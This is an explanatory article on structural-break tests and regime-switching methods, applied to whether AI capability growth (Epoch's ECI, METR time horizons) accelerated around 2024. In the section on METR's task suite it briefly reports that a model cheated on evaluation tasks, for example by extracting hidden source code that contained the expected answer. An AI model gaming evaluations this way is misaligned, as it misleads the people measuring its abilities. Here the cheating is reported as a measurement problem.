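# Structural-break tests and regime-switching models for detecting a changed growth rate

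## What a change in growth rate is, and the two ways a test can fail

Structural-break tests, Markov-switching models and changepoint methods are statistical tools for deciding whether a series of measurements has started to grow at a different rate and, if so, when. Economists developed many of them for series such as national output. Researchers now also ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are improving faster than they used to.

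Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after it, in data running to December 2025. A growth rate, or slope, is the yearly rise of a series on a scale where steady progress is a straight line. Epoch AI claims that the slope nearly doubled and stayed at the higher rate.

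A chart that gets steeper does not prove that the growth rate has changed. The steepening may come from the choice of scale, from a single jump after which growth continues at its old rate, or from chance, if a few strong models were released close together.

Claims about the pace of AI mostly concern three kinds of series. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the fall in the compute they need to reach a given level of capability. Nobody observes this fall directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, infers it from capability scores and compute figures. It puts the reduction at roughly sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from no reduction to fiftyfold. The two common measures of capability are the ECI and the time horizon of METR, an organisation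 that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

### Scales on which steady growth is straight

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor g every year follows Q = Q₀·gᵗ. On an ordinary chart this curve bends upward for ever, so it always seems to be accelerating. Taking logarithms gives

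log Q = log Q₀ + t·log g,

which is a straight line with slope log g. With logarithms to base 10, a slope of 1 means tenfold growth a year and a slope of 0.30 means doubling every year. The doubling time is 0.30 divided by the slope, so a slope ratio (the growth rate after a chosen date divided by the growth rate before it) of 2 halves the doubling time. Ho and colleagues use this relation when they turn a fall in the doubling time of METR's horizons, from 7 months to 4, into an acceleration of 7/4 = 1.75.

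The choice of scale can change the conclusion about growth, as three of Epoch AI's compute estimates show: 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 XL (November 2019), 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 (July 2025). In plain FLOP, the average yearly increase was about 33 times as large in the second interval as in the first, which someone who forgot to take logarithms would mistake for a higher growth rate. In base-10 logarithms, the slope fell by about half, from 1.21 to 0.59 a year, so growth slowed from about sixteenfold a year to fourfold. Three hand-picked models don't establish a trend, and the estimates are rough (the 90% interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵).

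The ECI needs no logarithm, because its construction already contains one. In the model of Ho and colleagues, the score of an AI model on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores respond to the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Rearranged, this reads

log(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D).

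Each extra point of capability therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor. Taking a second logarithm would make the results depend on where the scale's zero is, which is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The size of a point is also arbitrary, and changing it changes each slope but not the ratio between slopes. This fits Epoch AI's advice that only relative changes in slope are meaningful.

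Some outside evidence supports treating the scale as linear. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely track the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85), and when the ECI launched, about 5 points matched one doubling of the horizon. But the equal spacing of points follows from the S-curve that the modellers chose. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit about as well, so benchmark scores alone do not determine the curve's shape. A straight trend would become an accelerating one if the scale's upper end were stretched a little more.

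### The broken line and its look-alikes

The simplest description of a changed growth rate is a line with one bend in it:

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ) + error

Here y is the value of the series at time t, on a scale where steady progress is a straight line. The constant a is the level at time zero, and b is the growth rate before the break. The break date is τ (tau), which the analyst either fixes beforehand or estimates from the data. The term max(0, t − τ) is zero until the break and then equals the number of years since it. Its coefficient d is the slope change, the amount by which the growth rate permanently rises or falls. If there is no acceleration, d = 0. After τ the series grows at b + d a year, and the slope ratio is (b + d)/b. The error is the difference between the series and the two straight segments. For the ECI, Epoch AI estimated b at 8.3 and d at 7.1 points a year, with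 τ on 8 April 2024.

Several other changes to a series can look much like a slope change for a while. The rows below show made-up index values over nine years, with no noise.

| Shape | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 | 140 | 148 | 156 | 164 |
| Slope change | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 | 148 | 164 | 180 | 196 |
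| Level jump | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 | 152 | 160 | 168 | 176 |
| Smooth acceleration | 100 | 104 | 110 | 118 | 128 | 140 | 154 | 170 | 188 |
| Passing deviation | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 | 146 | 156 | 160 | 164 |

With the slope change, growth goes from 8 points a year to 16 and stays there. The level jump adds 12 points once, between years 4 and 5, and growth then returns to 8. Under smooth acceleration, each yearly rise is 2 points larger than the last, so no date stands out as the start. The passing deviation climbs above the steady line and returns to it by year 8. In year 5, the series with the level jump is ahead of the one with the slope change, and an observer whose noisy data ended there could argue for either a level jump or a slope change.

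A level jump is easily mistaken for a slope change if the model has no term for a jump. Fitting the broken line to the level-jump row by least squares (the method that picks the line with the smallest sum of squared misses), with whole years as the candidate break dates, puts the bend in year 3, before the jump begins. The fitted slopes are 8.4 and 10.8, a ratio of 1.29, although the series grew at a rate of 8 everywhere outside the jump. The remedy is to add a term that equals zero before τ and a constant c after it, so that the rise can be fitted as a jump when that describes the data better.

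Smooth acceleration is harder to rule out. A broken line with its bend in year 4 stays within 3 points of that row, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is nearly 7 points wide. A broken line that fits well is therefore weak evidence that the growth rate changed on a particular day, but it can still be decent evidence that growth is faster at the end than at the start.

A real change can also combine a jump in level with a change in slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four capability measures. On three of them, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to all other models. In Epoch AI's later fit to the ECI, the reasoning-model line was already about 4.7 points above the other in September 2024, when the first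 reasoning models appeared. That gap equals about nine months of growth at the other line's rate of 6 points a year. The reasoning-model line also rises faster, at 14 points a year.

### False alarms, misses and delay

A test for a break can fail by reporting a break in a series whose growth rate never changed, or by missing a change that did occur. The false-positive rate is the share of series without a break in which the test reports one. Power is how often the test reports a real break, so the miss rate is one minus the power.

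An example shows why reducing one kind of failure makes the other more likely. Suppose the true slope change is 8 points a year, and estimates of it follow a bell curve centered on that value, with a standard error (typical distance from the truth) of 4. The analyst reports a break whenever the estimate exceeds a cut-off, chosen so that this would happen only 20%, 5% or 1% of the time if the slope had not changed.

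| False-positive rate | Cut-off, standard error 4 | Power, standard error 4 | Cut-off, standard error 2 | Power, standard error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | 88% | 1.7 | over 99% |
| 5% | 6.6 | 64% | 3.3 | 99% |
| 1% | 9.3 | 37% | 4.7 | 95% |

With a standard error of 4, an analyst who allows only 1% false alarms misses a real doubling of the growth rate from 8 to 16 almost two times out of three. Allowing 20% false alarms catches most real changes but also flags one unchanged series in five. Moving the cut-off lowers one error rate only by raising the other. A smaller standard error can lower both, but it requires more or cleaner data. The ECI frontier in Epoch AI's analysis consisted of 17 record-setting models in four years, so getting more data means waiting for more models. This wait is the detection delay, the time between a real change and the moment a method confirms it.

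Ho and colleagues ran into this trade-off when they tried to build an alarm for sudden accelerations. They simulated benchmark results for artificial models, fitted a broken line to the frontier, and reported an acceleration when the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold. With moderate noise, the alarm detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, which is very quick. But in simulations with no acceleration it still went off 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation. On the historical data, the same procedure gave a ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2, so it reported no acceleration. A slightly higher ratio would have reversed that result with almost no difference in AI progress, so the estimated ratio with its uncertainty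 is nearly always more useful than the yes or no.

The chance that a reported break is false depends partly on how common real breaks are, so it is not the same as the false-positive rate. If one series in five contains a real acceleration and a test detects 90% of those, only about 37% of the breaks it reports are real when its false-positive rate is 38%, compared with about 82% when the rate is 5%.

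### Deviations that persist

The table of cut-offs takes for granted that the standard error is right. The usual formulas for it assume that each deviation from the trend is a fresh draw, unrelated to the one before, and series of AI progress often violate this. Serial correlation is the tendency of deviations to resemble the deviations just before them. A common way to write it is

eₜ = ρ·eₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

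where e is the deviation from trend, u is a new shock, and ρ (rho) is the share of the last deviation that carries over. With ρ = 0.7, a model that lands 6 points above the trend leaves later deviations of 4.2, 2.9 and 2.1 points, before new shocks come in. The series drifts above its line for a while and comes back, as in the last row of the table of shapes. An analyst who sees only the upward part may take it for a slope change.

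Serial correlation also makes a series seem to contain more evidence than it does. Carrying the record score forward each day turns four years of AI releases into about 1,460 daily values. Nearly all of them repeat the previous day's value, so the evidence still comes from a handful of releases.

When ρ = 1, the deviation never fades, so each shock permanently shifts all later values. The series then has a stochastic trend, also known as a unit root. The standard example is a random walk with drift, yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + uₜ, in which the series rises each year by μ (mu) plus that year's shock, uₜ, and has no fixed line to return to. If μ is 8 and the shocks in three successive years are +5, +3 and +6, the series rises by 13, 11 and 14 points. On a chart this looks like a faster growth rate, although μ has not changed.

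Which description suits AI depends partly on the kind of shocks involved. A lucky benchmark result affects one model and should not carry over to the next, whereas a training technique that every laboratory copies stays in all later models, much like a permanent shock. Capability series plausibly contain both kinds, and a few dozen observations are rarely enough to distinguish a ρ of 0.8 from a ρ of 1.

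### Looking back and keeping watch

The tests described so far are run once, on a complete series. Epoch AI analyzed the ECI this way, using four years of data that end twenty months after the estimated break. Monitoring means repeating the test as new data arrive, in the hope of catching a change while it is still recent.

Testing once and monitoring repeatedly need different cut-offs. A test's 5% false-positive rate applies to a single look. If an analyst repeats the test every month for a year and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Monthly looks share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5% and rises as monitoring continues. Keeping the false-positive rate at 5% for the whole monitoring period requires a stricter cut-off at each look, which means a real change takes longer to detect.

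## Preparing the series before testing it

A structural-break test takes the dates and values in a series as given. Someone has already decided which models to include, how to measure them and what scale to use, and each of these decisions can create an apparent break or hide a real one.

### Which models count

For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI prepared each of its capability measures in four ways:

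- **Records on release** has one point for each model that scored strictly higher than every earlier model. This is a frontier series.
- **Named releases** has the main numbered models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and leaves out minor variants.
- **Daily maximum** repeats the best score so far on every day until a new record replaces it.
- **Daily interpolation** draws a straight line from each record to the next and reads off a value for every day.

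The choice of series determines whether models like GPT-4.5 are included. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 in the fit by Ho and colleagues, below the 2.28 of OpenAI's earlier model o1, so a frontier series leaves it out. A series of named releases includes it as a point about four months of growth below the record, given that the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year. A series of all models also includes small, cheap ones, so its average can fall merely because developers release more of them.

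Keeping only record scores also biases the series upward. A measured score is the model's true capability plus an error, and a model is more likely to set a record if its error is positive. Suppose several equally capable models come out at about the same time, each with a standard error of 2 ECI points, which is roughly what the interval for Gemini 3 Pro implies. The best of four such scores is on average 2.1 points too high, and the best of sixteen is 3.5 points too high. If developers go from four releases to sixteen and stay there, the frontier series jumps by about 1.5 points. If the number of releases keeps growing, the bias also keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Both effects are small compared with growth of 8 to 15 points a year, but they matter in a window of a few months.

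A lucky record also excludes from the series models that are truly slightly better but had no luck, because their scores don't beat it. The frontier then looks flat until a clearly stronger model arrives, and the catch-up can be mistaken for an acceleration.

The release schedule affects the series even without measurement error. Suppose the laboratories improve steadily by 8 points a year and release a model every six months. The daily maximum stays flat between releases, so on average it is 2 points below the laboratories' current level. With a release every two months, the average lag is 0.7 points. Switching schedules therefore raises the series by 1.3 points, although progress has not sped up. Epoch AI uses daily interpolation to avoid this problem, in which a higher cadence "mechanically looks like faster progress". In the example, interpolation gives the same steady trend on either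 schedule. But interpolation needs the next record, so the most recent stretch is always missing, which is a drawback for monitoring.

Epoch AI's broad conclusions held under all four preparations. The release schedule alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the acceleration it found.

Models can also be missing because nobody measured them. METR publishes its estimates on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it warns readers not to treat as a complete record of the most capable models. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon. If a missing model would have set a record, the rise appears only with the next model METR measures, so the estimated break date may be too late.

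Including unreleased models can also change the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the slope ratio for Anthropic's models at 1.9, compared with the company's 1.7, because METR included models that were not yet public. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no change in the growth rate otherwise.

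### How the scale bends the line

Let f be a smooth function that converts one scale into another. By the chain rule, the growth rate on the new scale is

f′(y) × (growth rate on the old scale).

The factor f′(y) has the same value just before and just after the break date, so it cancels when one growth rate is divided by the other. A sharp bend therefore stays a bend on every smooth scale, with the same slope ratio at the break itself. But the conversion turns the straight segments on either side into curves. A test with 17 data points cannot measure the slopes at the break itself, so it compares averages over a year or two, and the curvature shifts those averages. As a result, two straight lines on one scale can fit the same few points about as well as a smooth curve on another.

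A conversion that bends causes more problems, and METR's time horizon may involve one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He estimated from the data how human working time converts into difficulty for an AI, whereas METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time. The fitted conversion is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

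An AI that improved steadily in Fithian's units would cross the flat stretch quickly, so its log horizon would grow quickly and then slow down. In the values that METR (2026) published in January, the frontier crossed this stretch between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025). Epoch AI dates the break in the ECI to the spring of 2024, within that period. But growth did not slow afterwards. The horizon grew 17-fold in the two years between those models and then more than fivefold in the nine months to Claude Opus 4.5. The later growth would stand out even more in Fithian's units, so his correction would probably move the break later rather than remove it.

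### From benchmark scores to one capability number

The ECI is based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together. The common two-parameter form of the theory applies the ECI's S-curve, σ(α(C − D)), to each question separately. Ho and colleagues instead use each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because results for single questions are often unavailable. They acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its weight.

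The fitting program starts with guesses for the unknown abilities and difficulties, predicts every score, and adjusts all the guesses together until the squared errors, plus a small penalty on extreme values, are as small as it can make them. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. But these links are sparse, because the fit used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

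A benchmark separates models only in the middle of its range. As Epoch AI explains in its introduction to the method, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, and a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. The loss of information starts well before those limits. For a benchmark with n independent questions and a known difficulty, the standard error of the estimated capability is approximately

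1 / (α·√(n·p(1 − p))),

where p is the model's score and α is the benchmark's sharpness. With 100 questions and α = 1, this gives:

| Score | 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of capability | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

At the frontier's growth of 0.55 a year, the error equals about four months of progress for a model that scores 50%, and more than fifteen months for one that scores 98%. Matching the 50% model's precision at 98% would take thirteen times as many questions. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the error, but only benchmarks hard enough for the model contribute much. The newest models usually have the fewest of these, so the error tends to be largest at the end of the series, where a test has to detect the new growth rate. Ordinary least squares gives an imprecise last point the same weight as a precise early one.

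The error at the end of the series can also be biased in one direction. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A model that then does well may be rated too highly until more scores lower the difficulty estimate. Each refit can also change old values, so a tester should never join values from two editions of the index.

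### Why agreement between two indices can mislead

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the ECI and METR's horizons may share a distortion, so if both bend in 2024, the two bends may not be independent evidence of a changed growth rate. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the time of the first reasoning models, and Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. On a sharper benchmark, the same gain in capability produces a larger gain in score. The α in the ECI formula should correct for this, but the correction is complete only if every benchmark follows the same S-curve.

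METR's formula has no such correction. It gives the probability of success as

σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. Each model has its own β, but the tasks have none. METR's suite joins very short software tasks to longer ones with many steps. If the longer ones separate models more sharply, steady progress would bend upward as the frontier passes from one group to the other.

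Lewis does not claim to have settled the matter. WeirdML V2, a single coding benchmark, showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's comparison, which fits his argument. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before the reasoning models, so the absence of a break is not very informative. Epoch AI's mathematics index did accelerate, but it is not independent of the ECI, because both use FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. I would not call the 2024 acceleration an artefact on this evidence, but the agreement between the mathematics index and the ECI is weaker support for it than agreement between two unrelated measurements would be.

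### A yardstick that changes

METR's first time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

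The new suite lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. The measured growth from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore rose from 4.7 doublings to 5.9, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new values mostly lie within the old confidence intervals, so neither suite is clearly wrong.

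METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. For its long-run trend, it kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used new ones from GPT-4 onward. Because only GPT-4's value was lowered and not those of its predecessors, the trend line is flatter before 2023 and steeper afterwards. METR noticed that the combined series was slightly less straight. Allowing for a jump in level where the new values begin would not correct this, because the revision moved the estimates for old and new models in opposite directions. It is safer to test only models that METR measured on the same suite.

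In March, METR (2026) reported a correction to the calculation. Its program had contained an unintended penalty on β, which made every fitted curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the long end of the suite, and a shallower curve crosses at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and changed earlier ones less, so the error had made the recent trend look slightly steeper than it was.

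Other reasonable choices also mainly affect the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected horizon of 12 hours. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, because the better record on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Excluding the publicly available tasks reduced it to just over 7 hours. Allowing for errors in the task lengths would lower it by roughly 25–40%, with large uncertainty, but the same adjustment made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 40% cut equals about three months of growth. That could change the result of a test on a year of data, but it would not make several years of growth look like stagnation.

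The suite also has a ceiling. None of its tasks takes more than 30 hours, and METR labels any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much then depends on the scoring. In some tasks it cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
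|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first and last values differ by more than 4.5 doublings, or about a year and a half of growth at one doubling every four months. Compared with the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 from earlier in the year, the first value suggests that growth had stalled, and the last suggests that it had sped up sharply. METR considers none of the three values robust, so whether a tester finds a break should not depend on such a point.

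METR changed its task suite again for its November 2026 update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used far longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Longer tasks raise the ceiling on what the suite can measure, but a series that combines results from both suites has the same splicing problem as before.

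### What to write down before looking at the data

Four ways of selecting models, two scales and three ways of scoring cheating already make 24 versions of one series. An analyst who tries them all has many chances to find a break, or to lose one. Before plotting anything, a tester should write down:

- the edition of the data and the date of the download
- which models count, including what happens to minor variants and unreleased models
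- the scale, and the reason for expecting steady progress to be straight on it
- the scoring rule for cheating and failed runs
- how much measurement error each point has, and whether uncertain points get less weight
- the range in which the measure is reliable, and what happens to values beyond it (deleting them removes the strongest new models and flattens the end of the series, so it is better to enter them as "at least 16 hours" and use a method that accepts lower bounds)
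- the suspected break date, if something other than the series itself suggests one, and whether the model allows a level jump
- the other preparations on which the test will run, with a commitment to publish every result, including those in which the break disappears.

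## Testing for one break, with the date known or unknown

An analyst who gets a suspected break date from outside the series can use a simple test that the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. The test compares the fit of one straight line with the fit of two, one on each side of the date. If the analyst instead found the date by looking at the chart, the same calculation needs a much stricter cut-off.

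### A date fixed beforehand

The Chow test has four steps:

1. Fit one line to all n points by least squares and add up the squared misses. Call the sum S.
2. Fit a separate line to the points on each side of the date. Call the two sums S₁ and S₂.
3. Calculate F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)].
4. Report a break if F exceeds the cut-off from the F distribution with k and n − 2k degrees of freedom, which any statistics program supplies.

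Here k is the number of coefficients in each line, two for a straight line (level and slope). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even if nothing changed, so a drop from S to S₁ + S₂ is not enough to show a break. The numerator of F is the drop per extra coefficient, and the denominator is the variance of the noise around the two lines. Without a break, both estimate the same noise variance, so F is usually close to 1.

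Suppose a series has 20 points, with S = 60 and S₁ + S₂ = 36. Then F = (24/2)/(36/16) = 12/2.25 = 5.33. The 5% cut-off for 2 and 16 degrees of freedom is 3.63, so we reject the hypothesis of no break. Only 1.7% of series without a break would give an F this large.

A large F can come from a difference in level between the two lines, so it does not show that the growth rate changed. To test the slope alone, the tester can fit the broken line with its bend at the chosen date and divide the estimated slope change, d, by its standard error. With 20 points, this t-statistic must be above 2.11 or below -2.11 to be significant at the 5% level. Adding a term for a level jump keeps a jump from being mistaken for a slope change, but it makes d less precise.

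The F test also assumes that the noise is equally large on both sides of the date. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides, prefers the Wald test, which can estimate the noise separately for each side. For two separately fitted slopes it is

W = (b₂ − b₁)² / (SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the slopes. Capability scores are a case for this version, because measurement error tends to be largest for the newest models. If the noise is the same throughout, the Wald statistic for all k coefficients together is simply k times F, so the example's 5.33 becomes 10.67.

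Chow's test is valid only if the break date is chosen independently of the data being tested. Someone who chose September 2024 before seeing any later scores, because the first reasoning models came out then, could use Chow's cut-off. The cut-off would not be valid for someone who noticed a bend in 2024 and then found an event near it, because AI companies launch so many products that almost any bend has a plausible cause within a month or two.

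### Very few points after the date

A line through two points fits them perfectly, so the ordinary Chow test is useless when only one or two models have come out since the suspected change. Chow's predictive version fits a line to the n₁ earlier points alone and checks whether the n₂ later points are further from it than noise would explain:

F = [(S − S₁)/n₂] / [S₁/(n₁ − k)]

S again comes from one line through all the points, and the degrees of freedom are n₂ and n₁ − k. Suppose the suspected change in the 20-point series comes after point 17, and the first 17 points give S₁ = 40. Then F = (20/3)/(40/15) = 2.5, which is below the 5% cut-off of 3.29. With a single new point, the test amounts to checking whether that point lies outside the old line's 95% prediction interval.

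A lucky benchmark score, a jump in level and a higher growth rate can each put the next point well above the line, so a significant result does not show which of them occurred. The test also depends on the errors around the line being normally distributed, because there are too few new points for their errors to average out.

Hansen describes a 2003 alternative by the econometrician Donald Andrews that avoids the bell-curve assumption. It calculates a similar statistic for the m newest points and for every run of m consecutive points in the earlier data. The p-value (how often a result at least this extreme would occur without a break) is the share of earlier runs whose statistic is at least as large. With 17 earlier points and three new ones, there are only 15 runs, so the p-value moves in steps of almost 7 percentage points. To get below 5%, the new points must have a larger statistic than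 every earlier run.

### A date found by searching

If no outside event suggests a date, the natural approach is to calculate F at every possible date and keep the largest value. Richard Quandt suggested this in 1960, using a closely related likelihood-ratio statistic. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that the date with the largest F is also the one at which the two lines have the smallest sum of squared errors. A tester who picks the bend by eye has therefore done roughly the same search informally.

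Chow's cut-off is wrong for the largest F across the candidate dates, because it limits false alarms for a single date chosen in advance. A crude correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of dates, so with 15 candidate dates, 1.7% would become about 25%. This overcorrects, because moving the break date by one point changes only one point's side. Neighbouring F values are therefore correlated, and the search amounts to far fewer than 15 independent tests.

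Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, derived the distribution of the maximum test statistic for long series without a break. Standard theory does not apply because such a series has no true break date for the estimate to approach as data accumulate. The distribution depends on how many coefficients may change and on the range of dates searched.

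In a corrigendum, Andrews (2003) replaced the original table of cut-offs with one from ten times as many simulations. The old values for eight coefficients had been too low, so a test at the nominal 5% level with the usual range of dates really had a false-positive rate of 8.4%. These are the corrected cut-offs for two coefficients, on the Wald scale:

| Dates searched | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
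| The midpoint only | 4.61 | 5.97 | 9.23 |
| Middle fifth of the series | 7.47 | 9.13 | 12.91 |
| Middle half | 9.09 | 10.78 | 14.61 |
| Middle 70% | 10.00 | 11.72 | 15.56 |
| Middle 90% | 11.08 | 12.80 | 16.57 |

The usual choice is the middle 70%. The example's statistic of 10.67 is then below the 5% cut-off of 11.72, though still significant at 10%. Its p-value, interpolated from the table, is about 8% instead of 1.7%. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021), a guide to break tests in Stata, shows the same effect with real data. In its test of weekly deaths against case numbers, the statistic is the same whether the user supplies the break dates or Stata finds them, and only the cut-offs differ.

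Under Andrews' distribution, a tester who searches the middle 70% of a long series for a break, but uses the fixed-date cut-off of about 6, will report a break in roughly 40% of series that have none.

The table also shows how prior knowledge of the date affects the test. A statistic of 10.67 would be significant at the 5% level if the tester had good reason in advance to expect a break in the middle fifth of the series, but not even at the 10% level with a search over the middle 90%. An analyst who wants to find a break therefore has an incentive to narrow the range after seeing the result, so the written plan has to specify the range.

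Hansen published a formula in 1997 for approximating p-values between the tabulated levels. Anatolyev later offered a numerical method that gives the large-sample p-value without simulated tables. Neither method corrects for a short series. With 20 points and a date fixed beforehand, the exact 5% cut-off on the Wald scale is about 7.3, compared with 6.0 for long series, so the other values in the table are probably also too low for 20 points.

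### Leaving out the ends

Trimming means leaving out possible break dates near the start and end of the series. A line fitted to the last two or three points follows their noise, so without trimming the largest F often comes from chance variation near either end. Stata's *estat sbsingle* manual cites Andrews' recommendation to trim 15% at each end when there is no better information. In a series of 20 points, this leaves 15 possible splits, from just after point 3 to just after point 17.

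However, trimming rules out break dates in the period that people arguing about AI progress care about most. In four years of evenly spaced data, 15% is about seven months, so the test cannot place a break in the most recent seven months. It may still react to a large change in those months, but it will date the change too early. Detecting a break that recent requires the predictive test or one of the monitoring methods.

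### Averaging over dates instead of taking the best

The maximum uses only the single best date. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, looked for tests with the highest power on average over the possible dates and sizes of a break. They arrived at two kinds of average of the Wald statistics W(τ):

Mean = average of W(τ)

Exp = log(average of e^(W(τ)/2))

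The exponential gives most of the weight to the largest values, so the Exp statistic is a compromise between an average and a maximum. Suppose the Wald statistics at five candidate dates are 2, 4, 10, 4 and 2 in one series and 8, 9, 10, 9 and 8 in another. The maximum is 10 in both, but the Mean statistic is 4.4 in the first series and 8.8 in the second, and the Exp statistic is 3.5 in the first and 4.5 in the second. A broad plateau like the one in the second series is common when a slope changes, because moving the break date by a few months hardly alters the fit. Each statistic has its own table of cut-offs.

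Mean is best for small changes and Exp for large ones by the standard Andrews and Ploberger used. Casini and Perron still advise using the maximum or Exp, because later work with a different measure of efficiency found Mean inferior. They also warn against the Lagrange multiplier (LM) version of the test, which estimates the noise from the fit without a break. A real break worsens that fit and inflates the noise estimate, which makes the break harder to detect. In some simulations with a shift in the mean and serially correlated errors, the power of the maximum LM test fell as the shift grew.

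All these tests are designed to detect one break, and they can fail when a series has several, for example when growth speeds up and later returns to its old rate.

### Cut-offs for trend lines

Andrews derived his table assuming stationary regressors, which are explanatory variables that keep fluctuating around the same level with the same spread. This limits the table's use for testing growth rates, because the explanatory variable in a trend line is time, which only goes up. That changes how the statistics at different dates move together, and therefore the distribution of their maximum. For a trend line, comparing 10.67 with 11.72 is thus only a first approximation.

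Hansen (1998), in *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models*, solved this with a simulation method, the fixed-regressor bootstrap, which allows trends among the regressors. It builds a separate cut-off for each dataset:

1. Search the real series and record the largest Wald statistic.
2. Keep the dates of all the points, but replace each value with random noise. The noise comes from a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the size of the fitted model's miss at that point.
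3. Run the same search, with the same trimming, on the artificial series and record its largest statistic.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose maximum is at least as large as the real one.

The artificial series need no trend, because the fitted lines absorb any straight trend and leave the statistic unchanged. The method keeps the real dates, so it also accounts for the irregular gaps between AI releases.

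The bootstrap correction can be large even in a long series. In his lecture slides, Hansen tests a forecasting equation for US output with seven coefficients and about 200 quarters of data. The largest Wald statistic is 27, just above the 1% cut-off of 26.72. The p-value is 0.8% from the table but 10.6% from the bootstrap. A frontier series of 17 models has about a twelfth as many points, though also fewer coefficients, so the table alone isn't safe to rely on there.

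Boldea, Cornea-Madeira and Hall (2017) later proved in *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* that this bootstrap and several related ones are valid for such maximum tests in large samples, under conditions that earlier users had mostly assumed. Hansen's version requires errors without serial correlation, which is a serious restriction for AI series.

### Testing the bend itself

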